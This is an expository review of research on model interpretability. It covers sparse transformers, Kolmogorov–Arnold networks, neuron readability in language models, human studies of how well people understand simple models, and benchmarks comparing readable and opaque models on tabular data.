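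The researchers doubt that sparse networks will ever be efficient enough to compete with the strongest models. One alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps that translate activations between them. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect, and they describe both results as preliminary.

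The circuits explain only the tasks that the researchers chose. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead sampled nonzero weights at random. To find when each weight matters, they set it to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. One weight mattered mostly around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

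They then tested each rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The table shows how many of the sampled nonzero weights had a rule that reliably passed.

| Model | Nonzero weights | Share with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Python model from Gao and colleagues | about 1% | 15.0% |
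| Story model, sparse | about 2% | 9.6% |
| Story model, dense | all | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, trained on general text | all | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the share of weights with a reliable rule about sixfold, but nine in ten of the sparse model's nonzero weights still had none. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the sparse models' predictions had a reliable rule. The rules were tested on new text from the same distribution as the old text, and this test did not measure whether sparse models generalise better.

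### Learned curves in place of weights

In an ordinary neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), each connection multiplies its input by a weight, and each unit applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, in which each connection applies a learned curve and the units only add.

A KAN with one layer and one output is an additive model, with one curve per input. With more layers it can also represent interactions, because the sums pass through further curves. For instance, a product can be written as

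xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²)

One hidden unit adds x and y, and another adds x² and y². The curve leaving the first squares its input and halves the result, and the curve leaving the second multiplies its input by −½.

The networks are named after a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which states that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from functions of one variable and addition. These one-variable functions can be too jagged to learn, so Liu and colleagues allow extra layers and assume that most functions in science can be built from smooth curves.

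To make a KAN readable, they minimise

training error + λ(total size of the curves + entropy of the sizes)

*KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* describes networks whose connections are learned curves. The size of a curve is its average absolute output over the training data, so penalising the total size works like a lasso penalty on whole curves. The paper found that this penalty alone didn't produce sparse networks. Four curves of size 1 have the same total as one curve of size 4 and three of size 0. Training therefore also penalises entropy, which measures how evenly the total is shared among the curves. The entropy is 1.39 in the first case and 0 in the second, so this penalty favours a few large curves. After training, the method removes every hidden unit whose largest incoming or largest outgoing curve is smaller than 0.01.

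Liu and colleagues demonstrate the method on data from the formula exp(sin(πx) + y²). They start with five hidden units and 15 curves. The penalty makes four of the units useless, and pruning them leaves three curves. A user can recognise a sine, a parabola and an exponential in the plots, or ask the program for suggestions. The program then replaces each curve with the named function, fits its scale and shift, and continues training. The error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, and the program outputs the correct formula.

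They also trained a KAN that had the right shape from the start, with one hidden unit. Its test error was lower than that of the five-unit version, which began to overfit when its curves became too detailed for the 1,000 training points. This is evidence that the simpler network generalises better within the range of the data, on a problem it can represent exactly.

To extrapolate beyond its training data, a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) needs the user to replace its learned curves with named functions. Each learned curve is the sum of a fixed smooth function with an adjustable weight and a spline, a chain of short polynomial pieces that are zero outside the region they cover. If an engineer fits a one-curve KAN to stopping distances between 30 and 80 km/h, the spline drops to zero at higher speeds, leaving only the fixed function, which is nearly a straight line there. The slope of that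 line is almost arbitrary, because within the training range the spline can compensate for any change in it. If the engineer correctly recognises the curve as a parabola and replaces it with one, the model can extrapolate. Equation-learning networks don't need this step because their units compute operations such as sines and products directly.

Liu and colleagues see the flexible curves as an advantage over symbolic regression, which fails when its vocabulary lacks the right function. A KAN can still approximate that function. For example, it can fit a Bessel function, which describes the vibrations of a drum, without having been given one.

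### Fairer comparisons with ordinary networks

Liu and colleagues reported that KANs reach a lower error than MLPs with the same number of parameters on small scientific problems. But according to *PowerMLP* (2024), a KAN layer takes more than 20 arithmetic operations per parameter, compared with fewer than two for an MLP layer.

*KAN or MLP* (2024) compared Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), both at equal numbers of parameters and at equal amounts of computation. On eight tasks of fitting known formulas, KANs did better on seven with equal parameters. With equal computation, the two were about level, with KANs ahead on two tasks and behind on one. MLPs did better on standard datasets of handwritten digits and small photographs.

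So KANs seem to have no general advantage in accuracy, though matching an MLP on formulas is still useful if someone can then read the formula. These comparisons measured only accuracy, not how often a reader can name the curves on real data.

### Readable neurons without a penalty

Sparse transformers and KANs are meant to be easier to read than ordinary networks, which may already be more readable than researchers thought. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the neurons of ordinarily trained networks are mostly understandable. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

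Part of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image network that was the source of the standard examples of neurons with mixed meanings. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. When he trained smaller versions, the neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of mixing unrelated ones.

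In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% or so of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About another 7% have two related jobs. These figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", and whether that is one job is partly a matter of taste.

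The improvements to InceptionV1 were meant to help deep layers learn, but they also made the network more readable. Because the new architecture changed both how the network learns and how readable it is, the result doesn't show that readable neurons improve prediction. If the same changes did make networks both readable and accurate, that would fit the built-in preference for simple functions that Mingard and colleagues measured.

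Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in another about a Gospel author. The link is that the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both, as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning.

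They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, but these neurons generally represent related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they tested whether such neurons are useful. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A network can have readable neurons and still be too complex to read as a whole. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts (specialised sub-networks) of one Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss for 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but many more in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from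 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The study does not test whether 90% of neurons have one main job.

These findings are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, because Cammarata, and Shone and Dunlap, looked at what individual neurons do, while Gao and colleagues counted the connections needed for a task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to connecting the two in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that the neurons of ordinary language models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of grammar. A researcher could read a hundred labelled neurons in an afternoon, but the weights between them would still be dense, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could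 explain hardly any individual weights in dense models.

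## Do people understand simpler models better?

Researchers usually measure how readable a model is by counting its parts, such as the terms in an equation, the nodes in a formula or the connections in a circuit. These counts don't directly measure how well people understand the model. Experiments with people have had mixed results, partly because readers want different things from a model.

A reader may want to predict what the model will do, spot its mistakes, or learn about the world from it. For example, the engineer's straight line for stopping distance is 3.68 × (v − 4.22), with the speed v in metres per second. The engineer can calculate its output by hand, such as 58 m at 20 m/s. She can spot a mistake, because the line gives a negative distance below 4.22 m/s. But she can't learn from it why a car needs that distance to stop. To learn that, she needs the formula v × (1.5 + 0.071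 × v), and she has to know that 1.5 is a reaction time and that 0.071 depends on how hard the car brakes.

### Predicting the model's output

Linear models are considered easy to read. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, gives several reasons. Each weight is the effect of one input, the effects add up, and the same change in an input always has the same effect on the output. But Räz expects people to find such models harder to understand as the number of inputs grows.

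Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with 3,800 people in four experiments. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some had a model with two inputs:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Other participants had a model with eight inputs. Within each group, some people saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded price, so little besides the presentation differed.

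In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw all eight weights of the more complex model were worst, behind even those who saw no weights. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result. So simplicity helped when people could see the model.

Understanding the model better did not help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-input model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input one. Everyone would have been more accurate on average by accepting the model's price.

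### Which kind of complexity slows readers down?

A model can be complex in ways other than having many inputs. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied several features of rule sets separately. They invented aliens whose food or medicine depended on simple conditions, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. A rule might recommend dairy or vegetables if it was rainy and the alien was grumpy. Participants used the rules to make a recommendation, check one, or work out whether changing a condition would change the answer.

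Some rules used an intermediate concept, a combination of conditions that came up more than once. The researchers either named the combination and defined it at the top, or wrote it out in full wherever it was needed. The table shows the estimated effect of each change on the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
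| One more item in each recommendation | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| One more intermediate concept | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
| One more repetition of each condition | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |

The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero. An extra concept slowed people about as much as five extra lines. Lage and colleagues had expected names to help, as they do in ordinary writing, but people were faster without them, when there were fewer, longer lines. This may be because readers have to look up a named concept in one place and apply it in another. The names were also new to everyone, and familiar names might work better.

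None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty probably showed up as extra time. They also analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because many failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already use such rules.

For formulas, the kind of operation seems to matter more than the length. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected answers from 334 people, whom they recruited through university departments and social media. Each person answered eight questions about randomly generated formulas. Some asked for the output at given inputs, and others asked how the formula behaved as one variable changed, such as whether it could become negative. The researchers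 multiplied the share of correct answers by people's average confidence and fitted a linear model to the result:

readability (%) = 79.1 − 0.2 × symbols − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × direct nestings of non-arithmetic operations

Adding a variable to a formula introduces two symbols and one operation, which lowers its score by 0.9 points. Taking the sine of a cosine lowers it by 8.6. A formula that joins ten variables and constants with nine arithmetic operations scores 70.8, while sin(cos x) scores 66.2 with only three symbols. A search that penalises length alone would choose sin(cos x) if both formulas fitted the data equally well.

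The fitted model explains only about half the variation in readability, and the formulas in the survey were fairly small, so length may matter more in much longer ones. When Virgolin and colleagues used their score instead of length in a symbolic regression program, it found formulas that were often longer but fitted better, with fewer nested functions. They thought these formulas were at least as easy to read as the shorter ones, but did not test this on new readers. The result supports Cranmer's advice to let users set the penalty for each operation, and is evidence against using node count as a proxy for readability.

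### When equal weights have unequal effects

Two models can have the same number of terms and still differ in how well people can predict their outputs. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, adds up weighted inputs like any linear model, then passes the sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. The weights therefore describe changes in the logarithm of the odds.

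Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, give an example with a weight of 1.61, which means that raising the input by one unit multiplies the odds by five. For a borrower whose risk of default is 10%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, so the risk rises by 26 percentage points to 36%. For a borrower at 25%, it rises by 37.5 points to 62.5%. The model therefore lacks the property that Räz describes, that equal changes in an input have equal effects.

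Their remedy replaces the S-shaped curve with a straight ramp that stops at 0 and 1. The weight of 1.61 becomes 0.31, and a unit increase raises the predicted risk by 31 percentage points for both borrowers. However, the new model rounds risks below about 7% to zero and risks above about 93% to 100%.

In a survey, AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan, the authors' own firm, saw the weights of small ramp and logistic models without knowing which was which. They had to say whether the output would rise or fall after a given change in one input, and by how much. Of 101 people invited, 36 gave usable answers. They judged the direction slightly better with the ramp model, by 3 to 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval). They judged the size of the change better by 23 to 50 points, and their most common answer to that question for the logistic model was "don't know".

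The sample was small and came from one company, but the gap is large and the participants worked with models professionally. The result also matters for additive models, because their curves for yes-or-no outcomes normally show log-odds too. A reader can see from such a curve that risk rises with age, but not by how many percentage points. The participants weren't asked to read curves, though, so the gap may not be as wide for curves.

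### Experts and a regression with one input

A straight line with one input is perhaps the simplest model anyone uses, and experts misread even that. In *The illusion of predictability*, Soyer and Hogarth (2012) showed 257 academic economists the results of such a regression and asked what the results implied for individual cases. The percentages below come from their working paper, *Econometrics and decision making* (2010).

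In one version, the estimated slope was 1.001, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.936 to 1.067, and the input explained half of the variation in the outcome. The economists had to give the probability that a person with an input of 1 would have an outcome above 0.936. The right answer is about 51%, because individual outcomes vary over a much wider range than the interval. 60% of the economists answered above 80%, treating the uncertainty about the slope as if it were the uncertainty about a person's outcome.

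The answers hardly changed when the input explained only a quarter of the variation. When the researchers added a scatter plot and the standard deviation of the errors, about half of the economists still ignored the scatter. Economists who saw only the plot answered faster and much more accurately, though many complained that they had too little information.

Senior economists and frequent users of regression did no better than others. Across the versions that included statistics, 35% of respondents answered accurately, compared with 51% of econometricians and 64% of statisticians. Only 9% of the economists contacted completed the survey. Those who felt unsure may have been more likely to drop out, in which case the profession as a whole would do worse.

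The economists understood the slope but misjudged the scatter of the data around the line, and a penalty on complexity does not reveal that scatter. An engineer who publishes her formula for stopping distance should probably also plot her 40 measurements around it.

### Catching the model's mistakes

Making models readable should help people notice a model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with unusual apartments, including an invented one with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-input model predicted an implausibly high price of $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even in a home for one or two people.

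People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its mistaken price than people who did not, so seeing the weights made them worse at correcting the model. The same thing happened in the second experiment. The researchers had not predicted a direction for the effect at first, since understanding a model could help people correct it or make them trust it more.

Two further experiments were designed to find out why. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the weights then did not make them do worse. In the fourth, with 800 people and only the two-input model, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people shown the weights did worse again, but with it there was no significant difference.

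The researchers think the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. The effect of the warning fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since telling people to look for a problem might also have made them trust the model less. Either way, the harm was avoidable. It would be easy to ask people using a simple model for their own estimate first, or to flag unusual cases automatically.

The participants were members of the public who priced one apartment after another. The researchers had used the same weights differently. They read the whole model, saw how much an extra bathroom added to its predicted price, and designed an apartment that it would misprice. They note that this would have been much harder with an opaque model. So a readable model does help people find errors, but the evidence favours inspecting it before use over watching its predictions one at a time.

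### Is a short equation an explanation?

Räz distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand the world. The experiments so far test whether people understand a model. The claims for equation discovery are more ambitious, because researchers who develop methods like SINDy hope a short equation will teach people how nature works.

In *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, Conor Rowan and Alireza Doostan challenge the idea that simpler models are easier to understand. They classified 16 papers on equation discovery and symbolic regression by what each appeared to mean by "interpretable". All 16 treated it as sparsity, often without defining it. Eight also used it to mean that a reader could see how the model behaves over a wide range of inputs, and only two used it to mean that a reader understood the mechanism.

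By their own definition, which rests on mechanism, a model is interpretable if someone can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it fills an empirical gap in a model derived from them. Suppose a sparse regression on a bending beam returns

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

where F is the force on the end of the beam and u is how far the end moves. A specialist will recognise ordinary elastic bending in the first term and a stiffening effect in the second. The equation also implies that beyond a certain force, pushing harder bends the beam less, which the specialist will reject as an artefact. But now let F be the hours a student spends revising and u the exam result. The equation is just as short, and nobody can say what its terms stand for, or whether the decline at high F is an artefact or exhaustion. What made the first equation interpretable was knowledge that the specialist already had. Kepler's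 laws likewise became interpretable only when Newton derived them, about 70 years later.

Under this definition, a new basic law can't be interpretable when someone discovers it, because there is nothing more basic to derive it from. Rowan and Doostan accept this awkward consequence, but they still see a use for sparsity, since a later theory is more likely to be able to derive a short equation than a neural network.

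Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions, such as those in criminal justice or medicine, instead of explaining opaque models afterwards. An explanation of an opaque model can't match it everywhere, or it would be the model itself, so a reader can't know whether the explanation is wrong in a particular case. With a sparse model, the reader can see the rule that produces the predictions. A court could check that a scoring rule with five inputs doesn't use race, and look for inputs that might stand in for it, without knowing why the five inputs predict reoffending.

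### Two formulas, two tests

Rowan and Doostan supply a pair of formulas on which the two views disagree. The first is an imagined result of sparse regression, for a substance with concentration c that varies over time t and position x:

∂c/∂t = −λ₁ ∂c/∂x + λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² + λ₃c − λ₄ |∂c/∂x| c

The first three terms on the right describe flow, diffusion and a chemical reaction. The last is short, but it corresponds to no known mechanism. If the λs are positive, a reader can still tell that this term vanishes where the concentration is uniform and removes more of the substance where the concentration rises or falls steeply. It never puts the substance back elsewhere, so it can't be a form of mixing. The equation does well by Rudin's standard because a reader can check all of it, but by Rowan and Doostan's it is not interpretable until someone can explain the last term.

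The second formula gives the energy stored in a stretched material. Other researchers found it by training a sparse neural network:

Ψ = 0.398J + 3.095 ln[ (1 + e^(−1.356I₂))^1.314 × (1 + e^(0.755I₁))^0.515 × (1 + e^(0.135I₁ − 0.319I₂ − 0.329J))^1.874 + 1 ] − 6.686

Here J is the material's volume relative to its volume at rest, and I₁ and I₂ measure how far it has been stretched. Hardly anyone could look at this formula and predict what happens if the stretch doubles. Rowan and Doostan nevertheless call it interpretable, because everyone in the field knows what stored energy is and how it fits into mechanics.

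Knowing that Ψ is the stored energy gives a reader reason to check the formula in two ways. The energy should be zero when the material is at rest, where I₁ and I₂ are 3 and J is 1. These values give −0.005, which is zero to within the rounding of the coefficients. A material at rest should also exert no force, so a tiny expansion in every direction should leave the energy almost unchanged, and it does.

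But Rowan and Doostan go further and say that the energy would be interpretable even if it were a neural network of the most general kind. This seems too generous. By the same reasoning, a network with a million weights that supplied the tyre friction in Newton's second law would count as interpretable. An engineer would know what its output meant, but she could not tell from reading the network how it computed that number or whether the number was sensible on ice.

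Rudin's standard is better for predicting a model's output, and Rowan and Doostan's is better for learning about the world. Spotting mistakes draws on both. The researchers who devised the example of a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms needed a model short enough to read, and they needed to know that a third bathroom is worth little to someone who lives alone.

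## Do simple models lose accuracy on ordinary test data?

Tests within the range of the training data partly support the common assumption that readable models predict worse than opaque ones. Plain linear models usually lose accuracy on tables of real data. Additive models lose much less, and on small or noisy tables the loss is often too small to detect.

In the 2000s, the statistician David Hand compared methods on a widely used public collection of tabular datasets. He found that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of far more complex ones, according to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020). Both kinds of model have improved since then.

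### Readable models ranked against each other

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest comparison of readable models. It uses 216 tables from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks (PMLB), a public collection. Of these, 137 are for regression, which means predicting a number, and 79 are for classification, which here means predicting yes or no. The comparison covers nine regression methods and seven classification methods, a total of 16, counting four twice because they appear in both lists.

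The researchers scored each regression method by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that it explains. The explainable boosting machine, the additive model built from tiny trees, ranked first, followed by symbolic regression with PySR, IGANN (an additive model whose curves come from small neural networks), and polynomial regression with a lasso penalty. Decision trees, nearest-neighbour prediction and plain linear models ranked lowest. The boosting machine's lead over symbolic regression was not statistically significant when the researchers compared R² values instead of ranks.

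The tables may flatter the winners. Billa and colleagues say that they removed synthetic tables, but the numbers suggest that many stayed in. PMLB has 271 regression tables. SRBench took its 130 problems with known equations from it, and *Random Symbolic Boosting* (2026) counts another 62 synthetic tables among SRBench's remaining problems. That leaves at most 79 real ones, well short of 137. The 62 mostly come from a test function that the statistician Jerome Friedman devised:

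y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − ½)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

A short formula can represent this exactly, and so can an additive model with one term for a pair of inputs, but a linear model can't. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports that the best symbolic regression programs perform noticeably differently on the Friedman tables and similarly on the others.

Symbolic regression did very well on small tables, but its relative performance fell as the number of rows grew. Billa and colleagues first suspected the time limit, but tripling it on ten large tables made almost no difference. The formulas stayed short regardless of the amount of data, so they attribute the decline to PySR's rule for choosing a formula. The engineer had the same trouble with that rule.

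In classification there was no stable ranking. The boosting machine had a slight edge, naive Bayes (a simple probability model) did badly, and the scores of the other methods overlapped. The researchers also tried to use a table's properties, such as its size and how linear it was, to predict which of two methods would do better. This worked for regression but mostly failed for classification, so someone with a yes-or-no problem has to try several methods.

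Billa and colleagues also describe an "interpretability tax" in training time. One of their methods, which searches for the best small decision tree instead of adding one question at a time, took about a hundred times as long as the ordinary tree method. It returned much smaller trees with slightly lower accuracy. The lasso also produces sparse models, but it trained in very little time and used fewer inputs than ordinary linear regression with no significant loss of accuracy. The extra training time seems to come from searching a large space of models rather than from sparsity itself.

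### Leaving out a quarter of the outcomes

Billa and colleagues repeated the comparison on test data that differed systematically from the training data. For regression, they sorted each table by its outcome, cut it into four equal groups, and tested on each group after training on the other three. If the engineer did this with speeds spread evenly between 30 and 80 km/h, the group with the longest stopping distances would consist almost entirely of speeds above 67 km/h. For classification, they changed the proportion of yes cases in the test data by up to a factor of two.

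The regression ranking hardly changed. The boosting machine, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest, while polynomial regression and decision trees dropped. Polynomial regression may have dropped because polynomials can change very quickly just outside the data used to fit them. The lasso did better than its low rank on ordinary tests would suggest.

This is only a mild test of extrapolation, because when one of the two middle groups is left out of training, the training data still contain both lower and higher outcomes. A model with the correct functional form can also score poorly, since sorting by outcome puts some rows in the top group partly because their noise happened to be large. Suppose the inputs explain a fifth of the variation, which Hastie and colleagues considered typical of observational data, and the signal and noise are both normally distributed. Even the true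 formula would then predict too low in the top group, by about one standard deviation of the outcome on average.

### Readable models against opaque ones

Billa and colleagues included no opaque models, so their results can't show how much less accurate readable models are than opaque ones, if at all. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

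They tuned every model, for a total of 68,500 runs. *GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, had mostly used default or recommended settings. Tuning can change which model is more accurate. The researchers who introduced IGANN reported that it could beat the explainable boosting machine. Billa and colleagues found the opposite, and think the results differ because the IGANN researchers had switched off the boosting machine's use of pairs of inputs.

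Readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones on some tables and still be less accurate on average. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) give a better estimate of how much accuracy readable models lose on average. They kept only 51 of 1,053 tables from earlier benchmarks, rejecting duplicates, synthetic data and tables that did not represent a real prediction task. For most methods, they then chose from 200 random settings.

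The methods were scored with chess-style Elo ratings. A method gains points when it beats another on a dataset, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The last column of the results table shows how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset, on average.

| Method | Elo rating | Gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted decision trees), tuned | 1475 | 7.8% |
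| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | 1236 | 15.0% |
| Random forest (an average of many trees), tuned | 1150 | 15.9% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1000 | 21.0% |

On these ratings, CatBoost should beat the explainable boosting machine on about four tables in five, but the difference in error is small. The explainable model's error was very roughly 8% higher, so where CatBoost had an error of 0.100, the explainable model would typically have one of about 0.108. The explainable model did slightly better than a tuned random forest, which is too complex to read. Linear models rated below even the untuned random forest.

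For a bank that prices millions of loans, an 8% higher error may cost a lot of money. In other cases the simpler model is about as accurate. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared models that screen people for heart disease from their survey answers. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439, an ordinary neural network 0.8432, and TabICL, a large neural network trained in advance on other tables, 0.8440. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.005 would not matter. The boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to score the 88,413 people in the test set, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

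*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2026), a systematic review, reports similar results. Additive models stayed competitive with neural networks, particularly on smaller datasets, and their loss of accuracy was modest on many tabular datasets. The review also found that much of the literature did not fully describe the datasets or network sizes, which makes individual results hard to check.

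### With only 250 rows

Parsimony should help most when data are scarce, because variance is then largest. Wilstrup and Kasak (2021) tested this on 48 PMLB tables in *Symbolic regression outperforms other models for small data sets*. They trained five kinds of model on 250 random rows from each table and tested them on the remaining rows, repeating this five times per table for 240 cases in total. Their symbolic regression program, the QLattice, chose among formulas with a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

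| Model | Cases in which it was best | Average place out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression (QLattice) | 132 | 1.7 |
| Random forest | 37 | 2.7 |
| Gradient boosting (boosted decision trees) | 36 | 2.6 |
| Lasso | 32 | 3.9 |
| Decision tree | 3 | 4.1 |

The tree ensembles fitted the 250 training rows very well but often did much worse on new rows, a sign of overfitting. The lasso scored similarly on training and new rows, but both scores were often low.

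Both researchers worked for Abzu, the company that makes the QLattice, and the comparison favoured it. Each rival had only about four preset settings, and the researchers used one setting for all tables instead of tuning it for each. A boosted model that learns more slowly or stops earlier might have overfitted less. The tables came from PMLB when about half of its regression tables were synthetic, so some of the QLattice's wins were probably on data generated by a short formula. The 240 cases are also repeated draws from 48 tables, so they are weaker evidence than 240 separate tables would be.

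Other results support the same conclusion, though less strongly. In *Where are we now?*, Orzechowski, La Cava and Moore (2018) compared four symbolic regression methods with nine standard ones on nearly 100 problems. They found that symbolic regression performed well even against gradient boosting, but was among the slowest methods. Billa and colleagues, who have no stake in PySR, also found that symbolic regression works best on small tables.

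None of these studies included TabPFN, the strongest current rival on small tables. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of synthetic tables. Given a new table, it takes all the training rows as input at once and predicts the missing outcomes without further training. Erickson and colleagues, two of whom helped to build it, found that its second version led by a large margin on the 33 tables within its limits of 10,000 training rows and 500 inputs. On tables with up to a million rows, a later version beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours.

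TabPFN can beat sparse methods even when only a few inputs matter. *TabPFN* (2025) simulated data from linear formulas of this kind, the case Tibshirani designed the lasso for. TabPFN tended to predict better than the lasso when ten or fewer inputs mattered. Its lead grew with more data and less noise, where the lasso's shrinkage of useful weights does the most harm. Against two penalties that shrink large weights less, TabPFN did better mainly when data were scarce or noisy.

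TabPFN gains accuracy from a bias towards simplicity, though it doesn't give people a model they can read. Its synthetic training tables were generated with a preference for simple structures, so it learned to favour simple relations.

TabArena included no symbolic regression, and none of its tables had fewer than 500 training rows, so it can't show which method would do better with 250. *TabularMath* (2026) compares PySR with TabPFN, but on noise-free tables generated by programs that solve school arithmetic problems with varying numbers. A prediction counts only if it gives the right answer. The researchers trained both methods on the 102 rows with the lowest outcomes and tested them on rows with higher ones. PySR answered 76.1% correctly and TabPFN 7.8%. PySR received only the primary inputs, which may have helped it. Even so, a gap this large suggests that being able to find an exact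 formula is a big advantage when the data follow one, which ordinary tables usually don't.

### Why so many models tie

On many tables, very different models fit about equally well. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set of a class of models contains every model f in the class for which

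L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

where f* is the model in the class with the lowest training error and θ is a tolerance, such as one percentage point. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set.

Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr argue in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) that, under suitable assumptions, a large Rashomon set is a sign that a simple and accurate model exists. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives the intuition. Suppose the set contains a complicated curve and every curve within some distance of it. Any simpler curve within that distance is then also in the set, and the larger the distance, the more likely it is that there is one.

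Label noise can bring simple models into the set of models whose error is within a given tolerance of the best. Suppose the tolerance is two points, and the best model is a complex classifier that is wrong on 5% of cases. A simple classifier that is wrong on 8% is then outside the set. Flipping each binary label with a probability of 20% turns an error rate e into 0.2 + 0.6e, so the two models are now wrong on 23% and 24.8% of cases. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.8, which puts the simple model inside the set. The gap is also harder to detect, because with 400 test cases the standard error of the complex model's measured error rate rises from about 1.1 points to 2.1.

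If the flipped labels are clerical mistakes, the simple model is still 3 points worse at predicting the true labels. If the outcome depends on chance, as when a person reoffends because no job came up, the complex model can gain only the smaller gap in accuracy.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how noise leads analysts to simple models in practice.

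1. Noise in the labels increases the variance of the errors.
2. Flexible models then overfit more, so their errors on training data and new data move further apart.
3. The analyst notices this in cross-validation and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees or models with a stronger penalty.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is close to the best one, which makes it likelier that an even simpler model will also do well.

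They checked several of these steps on real tables. When they added label noise to four tables, cross-validation chose shallower decision trees. On 14 tables, the share of near-best trees fell steadily as the allowed depth rose from one level to seven. When they flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 tables, the number of near-best trees rose on average.

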